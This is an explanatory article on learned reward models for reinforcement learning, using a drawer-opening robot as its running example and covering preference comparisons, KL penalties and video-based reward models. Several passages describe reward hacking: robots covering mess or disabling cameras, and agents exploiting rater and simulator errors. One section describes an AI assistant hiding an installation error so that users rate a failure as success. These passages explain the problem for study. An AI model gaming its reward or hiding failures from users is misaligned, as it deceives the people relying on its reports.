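# Learned reward models that combine human feedback, real-world outcomes and simulated outcomes

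## What is a learned reward model, and why train it on several kinds of evidence?

A learned reward model is a neural network that takes a record of an artificial agent's behaviour and returns a number, higher for better behaviour. Engineers then use reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, to adjust the agent until its behaviour scores well. The network learns to score from examples, which can come from people's judgements, from results that instruments record in the real world, or from results that a simulator predicts. The technique is best known from chatbots, whose makers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, but researchers also use it for games and robots.

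A robot arm is told to open the middle drawer of a three-drawer cabinet. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on a task like this. The arm and its software are the agent, and the cabinet and everything else the arm can touch make up the environment. At each step the agent observes the current state (camera images, joint positions) and takes an action (a small movement), which leads to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and it usually assigns probabilities to several possible actions. A rollout, or trajectory, is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt.

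After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number, which may stay at zero until the drawer slides open. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the total reward of a rollout τ, known as its return, as

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less (at γ = 1 they count in full). Training aims at the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[R(τ)]. "Expected" means averaged over everything that varies between attempts: the starting position, the response of the environment, the actions that the policy happens to draw. A policy that opens the drawer beautifully once in ten tries therefore loses to a clumsy one that manages it seven times, unless the reward also counts elegance.

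### Why hand-written rewards fail

The rules of a board game supply the reward, but for other tasks someone has to define it. For the drawer task, a designer with a simulator can do this in one line of code. Luo and colleagues, for example, count an attempt as a success when the middle drawer is at least 54 mm open. A designer can't write a similar one-line test for tidying a room.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can cover up the mess or disable its own cameras. If it earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in the way. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in a room that a robot might break. Some judgements are also impractical to make often. The robot should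 throw away a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray phone. It could settle doubtful cases by asking the people in the office whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask about every object.

Even a small simplification of the reward can reverse a decision. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a robot cleaning a house where the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3. A designer who overlooks these differences assigns 1 to each room. If the robot has to choose between cleaning only the kitchen and cleaning the attic and bedroom, the simplified reward is higher for the attic and bedroom (2 against 1), although the kitchen is really worth more (3 against 2.5).

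The true objective is what the designers or users want, but they never have a number that fully captures it. Training instead optimises a substitute score, called a proxy reward. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without serving the true objective, as when the cleaning robot switches off its cameras. Designers could give a yes-or-no reward for reaching the goal, but Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent then learns nothing from failed attempts. Adding rewards for intermediate steps speeds up learning, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that it also tends to reward things that are merely correlated with success.

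A reward model replaces the formula with a trained network. People compare or rate a sample of rollouts, the network learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward for the rollouts nobody judged. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says the purpose is to reduce how often people have to state their preferences while still having the reward reflect them. The process can be repeated several times, with people judging the improved policy's behaviour to refine the reward model. The learned reward may well be a better proxy than a formula, because people find it easier to recognise a tidy room than to define one. It is still a proxy, though, because the network predicts their judgements imperfectly.

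### Reward model, value function and world model

Reward models, value functions and world models are all learned networks used in this field, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose the arm has just gripped the middle handle but has not yet pulled. A reward model that scores the drawer's position gives almost no reward, because the drawer is still shut. A value function predicts the reward still to come, so its output is high if the policy usually completes the task from this point. A world model predicts what follows from an action, for example that the drawer will slide out if the arm pulls backwards.

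Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarizes the reward model as the question "How good is this whole answer?" and the value function as "How much reward remains from here?" A value also depends on the policy. The same grip on the same handle has a high value under a competent policy and a low one under a policy that always lets go, but a given finished attempt gets the same reward under either policy.

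A reward model and a value function can use identical networks, which explains some of the confusion between them. They differ in the quantity that the output estimates. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) started from the usual reward model for language, which learns to score only the end of a complete answer. Halfway through two answers, such models were mostly little better than chance at predicting which would turn out better. Nikulkov added two terms to the training loss that push each intermediate score towards the expected final score. In the largest model, accuracy at the halfway point reached 88.9%, without reducing accuracy at the end of the answer. One network could then serve as both reward model and value function during reinforcement learning, with 27% less peak memory.

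The term "world model" also has more than one meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes learned models of the environment that estimate both the next state and the reward, so a world model in that sense includes a reward predictor. In the narrower sense, a world model predicts what happens next but not whether it is good. Reinforcement learning can also work without any world model, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes, by learning directly from trial and error.

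### The training objective

With a reward model r in hand, the obvious plan is to maximise its average score. The usual objective subtracts a penalty:

J(π) = E[r(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the rollouts that the policy π produces. In the second, π₀ is the initial policy, from before this stage of training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the initial policy's. For each rollout from the new policy, we divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the initial policy. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio. It is zero when the two policies behave alike, and it grows as the new policy favours behaviour that the initial policy rarely produced. The coefficient β sets how much the average score must rise to offset a given increase in the divergence.

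This objective has an exact solution, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive for language models:

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

The best policy takes the initial policy's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. (Real training only approaches this solution, by repeated sampling and small updates.)

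Before reward training, one of Luo and colleagues' initial policies correctly opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of simulated attempts, opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%, and failed in some other way in the remaining 68.7%. Suppose a reward model scores any attempt that opens a drawer at 0.8 and all others at 0.2 (these scores are invented), and that β is 0.3. The formula then multiplies the probability of each drawer-opening attempt by e², about 7.4, relative to the others. After rescaling, the policy opens the middle drawer in about 42% of attempts and the upper drawer in about 35%, so the rates of success and of this error both more than double.

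*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model had training data, and that without it the policy can collapse onto a few responses that exploit the model's mistakes. Korbak and colleagues give another reason for the penalty, which would hold even for a perfect reward. Maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring output, and a language model that produces only one sentence is useless, however good the sentence is. This matters less for opening a drawer, where one dependable way of pulling might be enough.

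Many developers drop the penalty (β = 0) for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, according to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026). In that paper's runs on one set of maths problems, accuracy was higher and steadier with a lower β. The penalty matters most when the policy can exploit errors in the reward. Even then, it does little to limit mistakes that the initial policy already makes often, such as opening the upper drawer, because the policy can make them somewhat more often without drifting far.

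### Three ways to score the drawer

A person can watch a video of the attempt and notice the wrong drawer, a scratched front or a cup knocked off the cabinet, without anyone having listed these problems in advance. But watching takes time, and people disagree. Korbak and colleagues collect figures from work on language models, in which annotators agreed with one another 68% of the time in one project and 72% in another, and with the researchers 77% and 63% of the time. Those tasks were harder to judge than opening a drawer, so the figures are better evidence that people disagree than of how often they would disagree here.

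A sensor on the middle drawer of the real cabinet can record how far the drawer moved, without relying on anyone's opinion. But it measures only that distance, and someone has to install it. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that exact information about the state of objects is often unavailable or hard to obtain when robots work in the real world, so it scores robots from video.

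A simulator can run the attempt in software and read every drawer's position exactly. It is also fast enough for large-scale training. Each of Luo and colleagues' main training runs used 40 rounds of 126 simulated attempts, 5,040 in all, whereas they gave each trained policy 40 trials on the physical arm. However, the simulated cabinet may not behave like the real one. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of simulated attempts and 10.8% of 120 physical trials, though 120 trials are too few to measure the gap precisely.

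| Source | Cost | Delay | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person watching video | High: someone has to watch each rollout | Minutes to days | Anything the camera shows, including damage that nobody thought to list | Inconsistent verdicts, missed details, credit for behaviour that only looks right |
| Drawer sensor | Low per reading once in place, but each reading needs a real attempt | Seconds | One quantity, on the drawers that carry a sensor | Faulty calibration; no record of anything else that happened |
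| Simulator | High to build, then low per rollout | Almost none, and available before the real robot moves | Every quantity in the simulated state, over as many layouts as the designers build | Wrong physics or missing objects, so that simulated success fails on the real cabinet |

### The case for combining them, and the doubt

The reason to use all three sources is that their errors differ, as the last column shows, so one source may correct another. If the robot opens the upper drawer instead of the middle one and a hurried viewer approves, the sensor on the middle drawer still reads zero. Human feedback can also correct a measurement. A robot that opens both drawers passes a test that checks only the middle one, but a person would object at once. When Luo and colleagues trained the policy on the simulator's own completion signal, the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer, whether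 or not the middle one also opened, rose by 5.0 percentage points (with a 95% interval that only just excludes zero). The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed a similar combination, in which the reward draws on measured signals and users' feedback adapts it.

A second source of evidence helps less when it errs on the same rollouts as the first. Suppose two checks each pass one bad rollout in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one bad rollout in a hundred gets past both. If both pass the same bad rollouts, the second check adds nothing. Mistakes can coincide if, for example, a person and a video reward model rely on the same badly placed camera, or a sensor and a simulator apply the same 54 mm test.

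The drawer task shows that such overlap is a real problem. Liang and colleagues trained the Robometer reward model on more than a million trajectories, including real robot runs, simulated runs, human videos and failed attempts. They deliberately mismatched some videos and instructions so that the right behaviour for the wrong task would earn nothing. Robometer still scored an attempt that opened the upper drawer as highly as one that opened the middle drawer. When Luo and colleagues used it to train the policy, success rose by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training with a second video reward model, RoboReward-8B, raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points, so averaging the two would probably not have helped much. The simulator's completion signal, a different kind of source, did not share this error. Training with it raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures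 roughly unchanged (up 1.6, with a margin of 3.6).

Reinforcement learning makes any remaining error matter more than it would in a one-off evaluation, because the policy keeps producing new behaviour and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, even when the score is mistaken. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that exploited simulator flaws for extra reward, and the concern that agents may learn to exploit errors in human judgement. With enough training, the proxy can keep rising while the true objective stalls or falls, which is known as over-optimisation. The drawer robots had not reached that point, since their success rate was still rising. But on the physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials before Robometer training to 24.2% after it, which a developer watching only the success rate would have missed.

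## What can human feedback teach a reward model?

A person who watches two videos of the drawer robot can usually pick the better attempt. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each attempt, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that people compare short clips much more consistently than they score them. The usual reward model therefore learns from comparisons, which it converts into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

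### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each rollout a hidden strength p, which is a positive number. The probability that a person prefers rollout A to rollout B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A ≻ B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A network's output can be negative, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* rewrites each strength as the exponential of an unrestricted score, p = eʳ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p(A) then gives

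P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores make the choice a coin toss, and a gap of 2 means that the person picks the higher-scoring rollout 88% of the time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula from a different starting point, in which the perceived difference in quality is the true difference plus random noise with a logistic distribution.

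To train the network, engineers compare its predictions with what people chose, using the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[μ · log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − μ) · log P(B ≻ A)]

Here μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. For example, suppose the current network gives 1.2 to an attempt that opens the middle drawer and 0.4 to one that opens the upper drawer (invented scores). The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first attempt is 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the person does prefer the first attempt, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if the person prefers the second.

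Training then raises the score of the chosen option and lowers the score of the other, in proportion to the probability that the network gave to the choice the person didn't make. That probability is 0.31 after the expected choice and 0.69 after the surprising one. An accidental click on an obvious pair could therefore move the scores a long way in the wrong direction. Christiano and colleagues guard against this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of a choice never exceeds 95%, however large the gap between the scores.

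### Scores without a zero

Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 0.8 and every prediction unchanged. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the general result that if people see everything and choose according to the formula, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every rollout except for one constant added to all of them. As long as comparisons are the only source of reward, the unknown constant does no harm, because it doesn't change which policy is best.

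Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot show whether the typical score per step should be +0.1 or −0.1. This ambiguity can do harm once engineers add a second signal. Suppose the robot receives a learned score at every step, plus 1 point from the drawer sensor when the drawer opens, which ends the attempt. At +0.1 per step, an arm that dawdles for 50 steps collects 5 points, more than an arm that opens the drawer at once. At −0.1, the arm gains by ending the attempt quickly, by any means available.

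Christiano and colleagues shifted the average score to zero, a convention that doesn't measure anything. They also removed every rule that ended a task based on the agent's behaviour, because stopping an attempt when a robot falls over reveals that falling is bad.

The scale of the scores also makes them hard to combine with other measurements. A gap of 0.8 between two attempts describes how often people choose one over the other, and can't be converted into millimetres of drawer movement. To keep training stable, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1 on robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari games. A sensor bonus of 1 point would be similar in size to the variation in the robot scores but much larger than the variation in the Atari scores.

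Engineers also cannot treat a score above some threshold as a pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single Bradley–Terry score is not a probability of being correct and needs further calibration before it can be used as a safety gate. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software-writing agents, fits the scores only among rollouts with the same outcome and re-centres them, since only their relative values affect the reward.

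### Games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips and usually took 3 to 5 seconds per pair. Meanwhile the policy trained on the reward model's current scores, and its behaviour supplied new clips. The agent never received the tasks' real reward, which the researchers used only to measure the results. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience.

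With 700 human comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as those trained on the real reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. On Qbert, the agent failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, the agent did better with human feedback than with the real reward under the same learning algorithm, because it rarely passed another car by chance and people gave it credit for any progress towards passing one. Each result with real human feedback came from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

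The method also taught behaviour for which no reward existed. In under an hour, the researchers made 900 comparisons themselves and trained a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips. The cost was low even in 2017. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

However, when all the comparisons came from the start of training, the agents sometimes behaved oddly. In Pong, the reward model learned only part of the game from the early clips, so one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

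*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations to comparisons between clips of play. An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each of nine games, and the agent first learned to imitate this play. It then improved through reinforcement learning on a reward model. The largest label budget was 6,800 comparisons, which covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps. In most runs, a program replaced the human rater and chose whichever clip had earned more points.

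Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and exceeded human performance in two, Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They helped most in games where an agent rarely finds a reward by itself, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where comparisons alone produced no progress. In Enduro, where the expert played rather badly, the demonstrations made the agent worse.

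Real raters did about as well as the program in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They mislabelled 5–10% of pairs, which seriously harmed results only in Montezuma's Revenge. Their attempts to coach the agent were a larger problem. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball over clips in which it scored, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive.

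Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. No game showed a significant gain, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed. The labels behind these models reflected the games' own scores, so careless raters can't explain the result. Part of the explanation is that a comparison of two 1.7-second clips doesn't show when in each clip the reward was due, and an agent can exploit that imprecision.

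The researchers saw no persistent reward hacking while labelling continued. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips and raters could rate it lower. This is good evidence for keeping people involved throughout training, at least in Atari, where an exploit does no harm while it lasts. Even there, the agents' scores sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

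### Marking progress within one attempt

Comparing two clips works less well when they have little in common. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's work on agents in a simulated 3D house, where a person gave instructions and asked questions for five minutes at a time. One episode might involve lining up yellow fruit and another putting a tissue roll in the bath, so it makes little sense to ask which went better.

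So raters instead watched a recording of a single episode and marked the moments when the agent made progress towards the goal or moved away from it, about 14 times per episode. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf, raters gave a positive mark when the agent picked up the duck and a negative mark when it wandered into the wrong room. The team collected about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes.

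Their method, "Inter-temporal Bradley–Terry", treats each mark as a comparison between an earlier and a later moment. A network assigns a utility U(t) to everything that has happened up to time t. If only positive marks lie between times t₁ and t₂, the rater counts as preferring the later moment, with probability

P(t₂ ≻ t₁) = σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁))

Negative marks reverse the preference. Training skips pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them, and where there are no marks it pulls the two utilities together. The reward for each step is then the change in utility:

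rₜ = U(t+1) − U(t)

Any constant in U cancels out of this difference, so an agent that stands still earns nothing. This removes the incentive to delay that a constant score per step would create.

The agents first learned by imitating people, then trained on this reward while continuing to imitate. In live sessions, people judged 89% of interactions with these agents successful. That is 93% of the human success rate in the same role, and significantly higher than the rate for agents that only imitated. On a test of placing one object next to another, the success rate roughly doubled. The researchers also trained agents on hand-written rewards for six such tests. Those agents did well on the tests but poorly with people, whose requests varied far more.

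A second round of feedback improved the agent further on tower-building. The team collected new episodes from the improved agent, updated the reward model and trained again, and the resulting agent scored better than human players. Tower-building was a single task chosen as a proof of concept. Gains in question-answering were generally smaller than gains in movement.

### Six kinds of feedback

People can express judgements in other ways besides comparisons, demonstrations and progress marks. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six types of feedback in ten simulated environments, of which six involve moving a simulated body, three involve driving and one involves a robot arm. No people took part. The researchers generated about 10,000 items of each type from the tasks' true rewards and from expert policies.

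| Feedback type | What the reward model receives | How the researchers simulated it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A mark from 1 to 10 for a segment of behaviour | Divide the range of true returns into ten equal bands |
| Comparison | The better of two segments | Pick the higher true return and drop near-ties |
| Demonstration | An example of good behaviour | Run expert policies, keep the best result and rank it above random behaviour |
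| Correction | An improved version of a given segment | Restart an expert from the same state and keep the result if it scores higher |
| Description | A value for a kind of situation | Group similar states and actions and average their true reward |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two kinds of situation | Compare the averages of two groups |

The two descriptive types of feedback generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best in Swimmer, a simulated swimming task. Other types matched or beat comparisons in several environments, which challenges the use of comparisons as the default. Descriptions were also more robust to added noise.

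This ranking may not hold when real people give the feedback. A simulated description gives the network the average true reward for one narrow kind of situation, whereas a rating covers up to 50 steps without showing which of them mattered. It seems unlikely that a person could supply 10,000 such averages accurately, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are difficult to collect in practice.

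In their results, a learned reward's correlation with the true reward also didn't reliably predict how well agents trained on it would perform. Some Humanoid agents came close to expert performance after training on rewards that correlated poorly with the true one, while some Ant agents trained on highly correlated rewards were mediocre. Checking a reward model against held-out data therefore can't replace training a policy on it and measuring what the policy does.

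Combining feedback types helped only sometimes. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single type in HalfCheetah, but did no better than the average single type in Walker2d. The team also tried giving more weight to the more certain models, but acknowledges that the uncertainty estimates may have been poor. In a preliminary experiment on HalfCheetah, every pair of types without corrections did better than either type alone, while adding corrections, the weakest type there, made combinations worse.

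Given that one true reward lay behind all six types, I'd have expected averaging to do better if variety alone were enough. An equal average gives a poor source as much say as a good one. (A more general probability model can interpret every type as a choice among options, and becomes useful when sources disagree.)

### What people cannot supply

People can only judge what they see. Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalty for large torques from their robot tasks because viewers cannot see torque, though a sensor could easily measure it.

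An agent may also learn to hide information from the user. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant tries to install software, fails, and can either show the error message or discard it. With invented numbers, suppose a successful installation is worth 1, a failed one is worth −1, and a user who sees no error believes with probability 0.8 that the installation worked. The user then values the log without an error at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the log with the error at −1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the user prefers the hidden failure 83% of the time, although both installations failed. More comparisons won't correct this, because they only measure the user's mistaken belief more precisely. Lang and colleagues show that modelling what the user could see sometimes recovers the true return, but that the return remains ambiguous in other realistic cases.

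Raters who can see everything may still overlook the differences that matter. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses raters who then fall back on defaults, such as a liking for familiar formats or short answers. A consistent default fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so the network learns it as if it were a considered preference.

Delayed effects are even harder for people to judge. A robot that yanks the drawer open may loosen the handle a little each time, but someone watching a two-second clip would probably approve. Longer recordings help only if people can trace the consequences. Abramson and colleagues warn that their own raters may favour judgements easy to make on the spot, which would produce short-sighted agents. Simulating the consequences before asking people to judge the behaviour could help.

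Finally, people may fail to recognise a strategy that is better than their own. The backflips show that judging takes less skill than doing, but it still takes some. In Breakout, a strong player tunnels through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The expert demonstrations that Ibarz and colleagues used did not include tunnelling, and labels that automatically ranked those demonstrations above the agent's early play lowered the agent's score. Abramson and colleagues describe a similar risk for progress marks, where an agent may avoid a step that raters usually mark as a mistake, even when that step is the only way to reach the goal. If the drawer robot hooked the handle with its wrist, a viewer might well think it had fumbled, but a sensor on the drawer would record the same drawer movement as in an ordinary pull.

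## How do measured outcomes become reward?

A sensor measures how far the middle drawer is open. To turn that distance into reward, an engineer has to choose a test, such as an opening of at least 54 mm, and decide when to apply it. A robot arm that opens the drawer and then knocks it shut passes if the test uses the widest opening during the attempt, but fails if it uses the final position. The learning algorithm then has to determine which earlier actions contributed to the result, a problem known as credit assignment.

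Where no sensor exists, people can apply a test fixed in advance. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained robots to fold laundry, among other jobs. An attempt at a T-shirt or a pair of shorts counts as a success if the robot folds the garment and stacks it in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds. For another experiment, the researchers also required the collar to face up, so a shirt that passed the first test could fail the second.

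### Why one label teaches slowly

The folding robot's arms receive 50 position commands a second, so as many as 10,000 commands can share one success label. Discounting is the simplest way to divide the credit, but it ignores what each command did. With a discount factor of 0.99, a command given 20 seconds before the success gets about 0.00004 of the reward. With a factor of 1, every command gets full credit, including fumbles the robot recovered from. Fumbles are presumably more common in failed attempts, so averaging over enough attempts will give them less credit than other commands, but each attempt takes a real robot minutes.

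Learning from outcomes is harder when successes are rare. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, 66% of batches of eight attempts contain no success. Every attempt in such a batch has the same label, so an algorithm that learns by comparing attempts learns nothing from the batch.

Liang and colleagues measured how much slower policies learn from a success label alone, using two simulated tasks that were new to their reward model, Robometer. Policies that received Robometer's scores throughout each attempt needed a quarter to a half as much experience as policies that received only the label. The researchers chose tasks on which the label alone eventually leads to nearly 100% success, so the difference was in learning speed.

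### Robometer: a score for every frame

Robometer starts from a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together. Its input is a written instruction and one or two videos, which the researchers reduce to eight frames each for training. They insert a marker after every frame of the first video, and two small output networks, or heads, take the model's internal state at each marker as input. The progress head scores progress from 0 to 1, and the success head estimates whether the task is complete. The markers have no access to later frames, so both estimates are available while the robot is still moving. A third head, the preference head, uses a final marker after the second video to estimate which video shows the instruction carried out better.

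The training loss adds the errors of the three heads with equal weight:

loss = L(preference) + L(progress) + L(success)

The preference term is the cross-entropy loss used for human comparisons, but the predicted probability comes from a head that takes both videos as input, not from the difference between two scores.

For the progress term, frame t of an expert demonstration with T frames has the target t/T. In an eight-frame video the targets rise from 0.125 to 1 in equal steps. The head spreads its prediction over ten bins, and the average across the bins becomes the score. The success target is 0 until the last frame, where it is 1. (Some operators let the camera run on after the task was finished, so the researchers inspected ten recordings from each data source to find out where the task really ended.)

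This rule needs no human labelling, but it measures elapsed time. The fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5 even if the gripper hasn't yet touched the handle, and an expert who pauses still appears to make progress. Since t/T is 1 minus the fraction of the demonstration that remains, the progress score resembles a value function for the expert more than a record of how far the drawer has moved.

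The rule gives the wrong target for failed attempts, because the last frame would be assigned a 1 with the drawer still shut. People could label each frame by hand, but that is expensive, and progress in a failed attempt may rise and fall several times. Comparisons are much easier to obtain. If one robot followed an instruction and another failed to, the first video should rank higher, and nobody has to decide how much progress the second robot made. Robometer therefore learns only from comparisons when failures are unlabelled. The researchers also made artificial failures by running part of an expert video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and gave those frames falling progress targets.

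The preference head has its own output, so the comparisons can influence the progress score of a real failed run only through the layers that the heads share. Tests by Liang and colleagues suggest that this indirect influence is strong. They collected 976 new videos at three institutions, with five types of robot and human hands, and checked whether the final progress scores correctly ranked failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A model trained on progress alone reached 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed runs to the comparisons raised it to 0.64 (the paper's text gives 0.66).

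A second measure, the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful videos, hardly changed between the three versions (0.93, 0.95 and 0.94). A model that simply output the elapsed time would get a perfect 1, so a high value is weak evidence that a reward model can recognise failure.

Robometer's training data covered 21 types of robot. The strongest competing model, RoboReward, reached a τ of 0.50. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, it reached 0.55, so Robometer's larger dataset accounts for more of its lead than its training method does. RoboReward's five-point scale may also lower its τ, because tied scores get no credit on this measure.

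On a real robot arm, reinforcement learning with Robometer raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so luck could explain part of the difference between 17 successes and 11. The difference was clearer on a two-stage task, where Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70% and RoboReward produced no improvement. Robometer also determined when an attempt was complete, so people only had to reset the scene. RoboReward was bad at determining this because it often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object, and Robometer had the same fault on the drawers.

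### RoboReward: one mark at the end

The model in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) has a simpler output, a single score from 1 to 5 for a whole attempt. A score of 1 means that nothing relevant to the task has changed, 4 means that one minor requirement is missing, and 5 means that the result satisfies every requirement.

They settled on this scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. They trained a vision-language model to predict success, continuous progress or progress in five steps, and then trained policies on its predictions. Both progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's success signal, but the learned success label did much worse. The simulator's signal was also yes-or-no, so a yes-or-no reward was good enough if it was accurate. The learned label probably did worse because every mistake turned a failure into a full success or the reverse,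 whereas a progress score can be slightly wrong.

Most robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues created some by changing the instructions paired with videos. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot earns full marks for that task. It earns partial credit if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and none if the instruction was to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short to show unfinished work. Another model checked the marks, and the training set had 45,072 examples.

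When the smaller of the two RoboReward models was trained without these artificial failures, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 marks. Its error stayed at about 0.80 on one type of robot for which the training data already included real failures, so real failures on one type of robot did not teach the model to recognise failures on others.

The larger model had an average error of 0.67 marks on 2,831 human-checked examples. That was the lowest of 22 models, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69. But the error varied widely and reached 1.39 marks on recordings of one two-armed robot.

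Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, including opening a drawer. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person, success or failure | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 1 to 5 | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, 1 to 5 | 10% | 45% |

The person's yes-or-no verdict was less detailed than RoboReward's marks but produced better policies, presumably because it was right more often. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, had an average error of 0.91 marks in the earlier test and helped least.

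In simulation, too, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This is more encouraging than the result of Metz and colleagues, who found that agreement with the true reward poorly predicted an agent's later performance. But Lee and colleagues mainly compared versions of one model at different stages of training, while Metz and colleagues compared rewards learned from different kinds of feedback.

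### RECAP: learning from the robot's own attempts

Robometer's progress targets come from experts, who don't make the same mistakes as the robot. Physical Intelligence's method, RECAP, also learns from the robot's own attempts. It trains π∗0.6, a policy that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and the label determines the reward at every step:

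- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt
- −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

The return of a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps before the last one, so every extra step costs a point.

In RECAP, Amin and colleagues train a separate value function on the returns that followed each moment of the recorded attempts. For a successful attempt, the target is minus the number of steps remaining, divided by the length of the longest attempt at the task, so it falls between −1 and 0. On an expert demonstration, Robometer's progress score minus 1 is almost the same quantity, except that Liang and colleagues divide by the length of the demonstration itself. RECAP, however, updates its value function after each round of robot attempts, so its estimates come to reflect where that particular robot loses time or fails.

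Changes in the value then turn the one label at the end of an attempt into a separate score for each part of it. The advantage of an action is the reward over the next N steps, plus the value at the end of them, minus the value at the start. Suppose the value function predicts that a fold will take 400 more steps, and after 50 steps it predicts 300 more. The advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the prediction. If the robot instead drops a sleeve and the prediction after 50 steps rises to 420, the advantage is −50 − 420 + 400 = −70.

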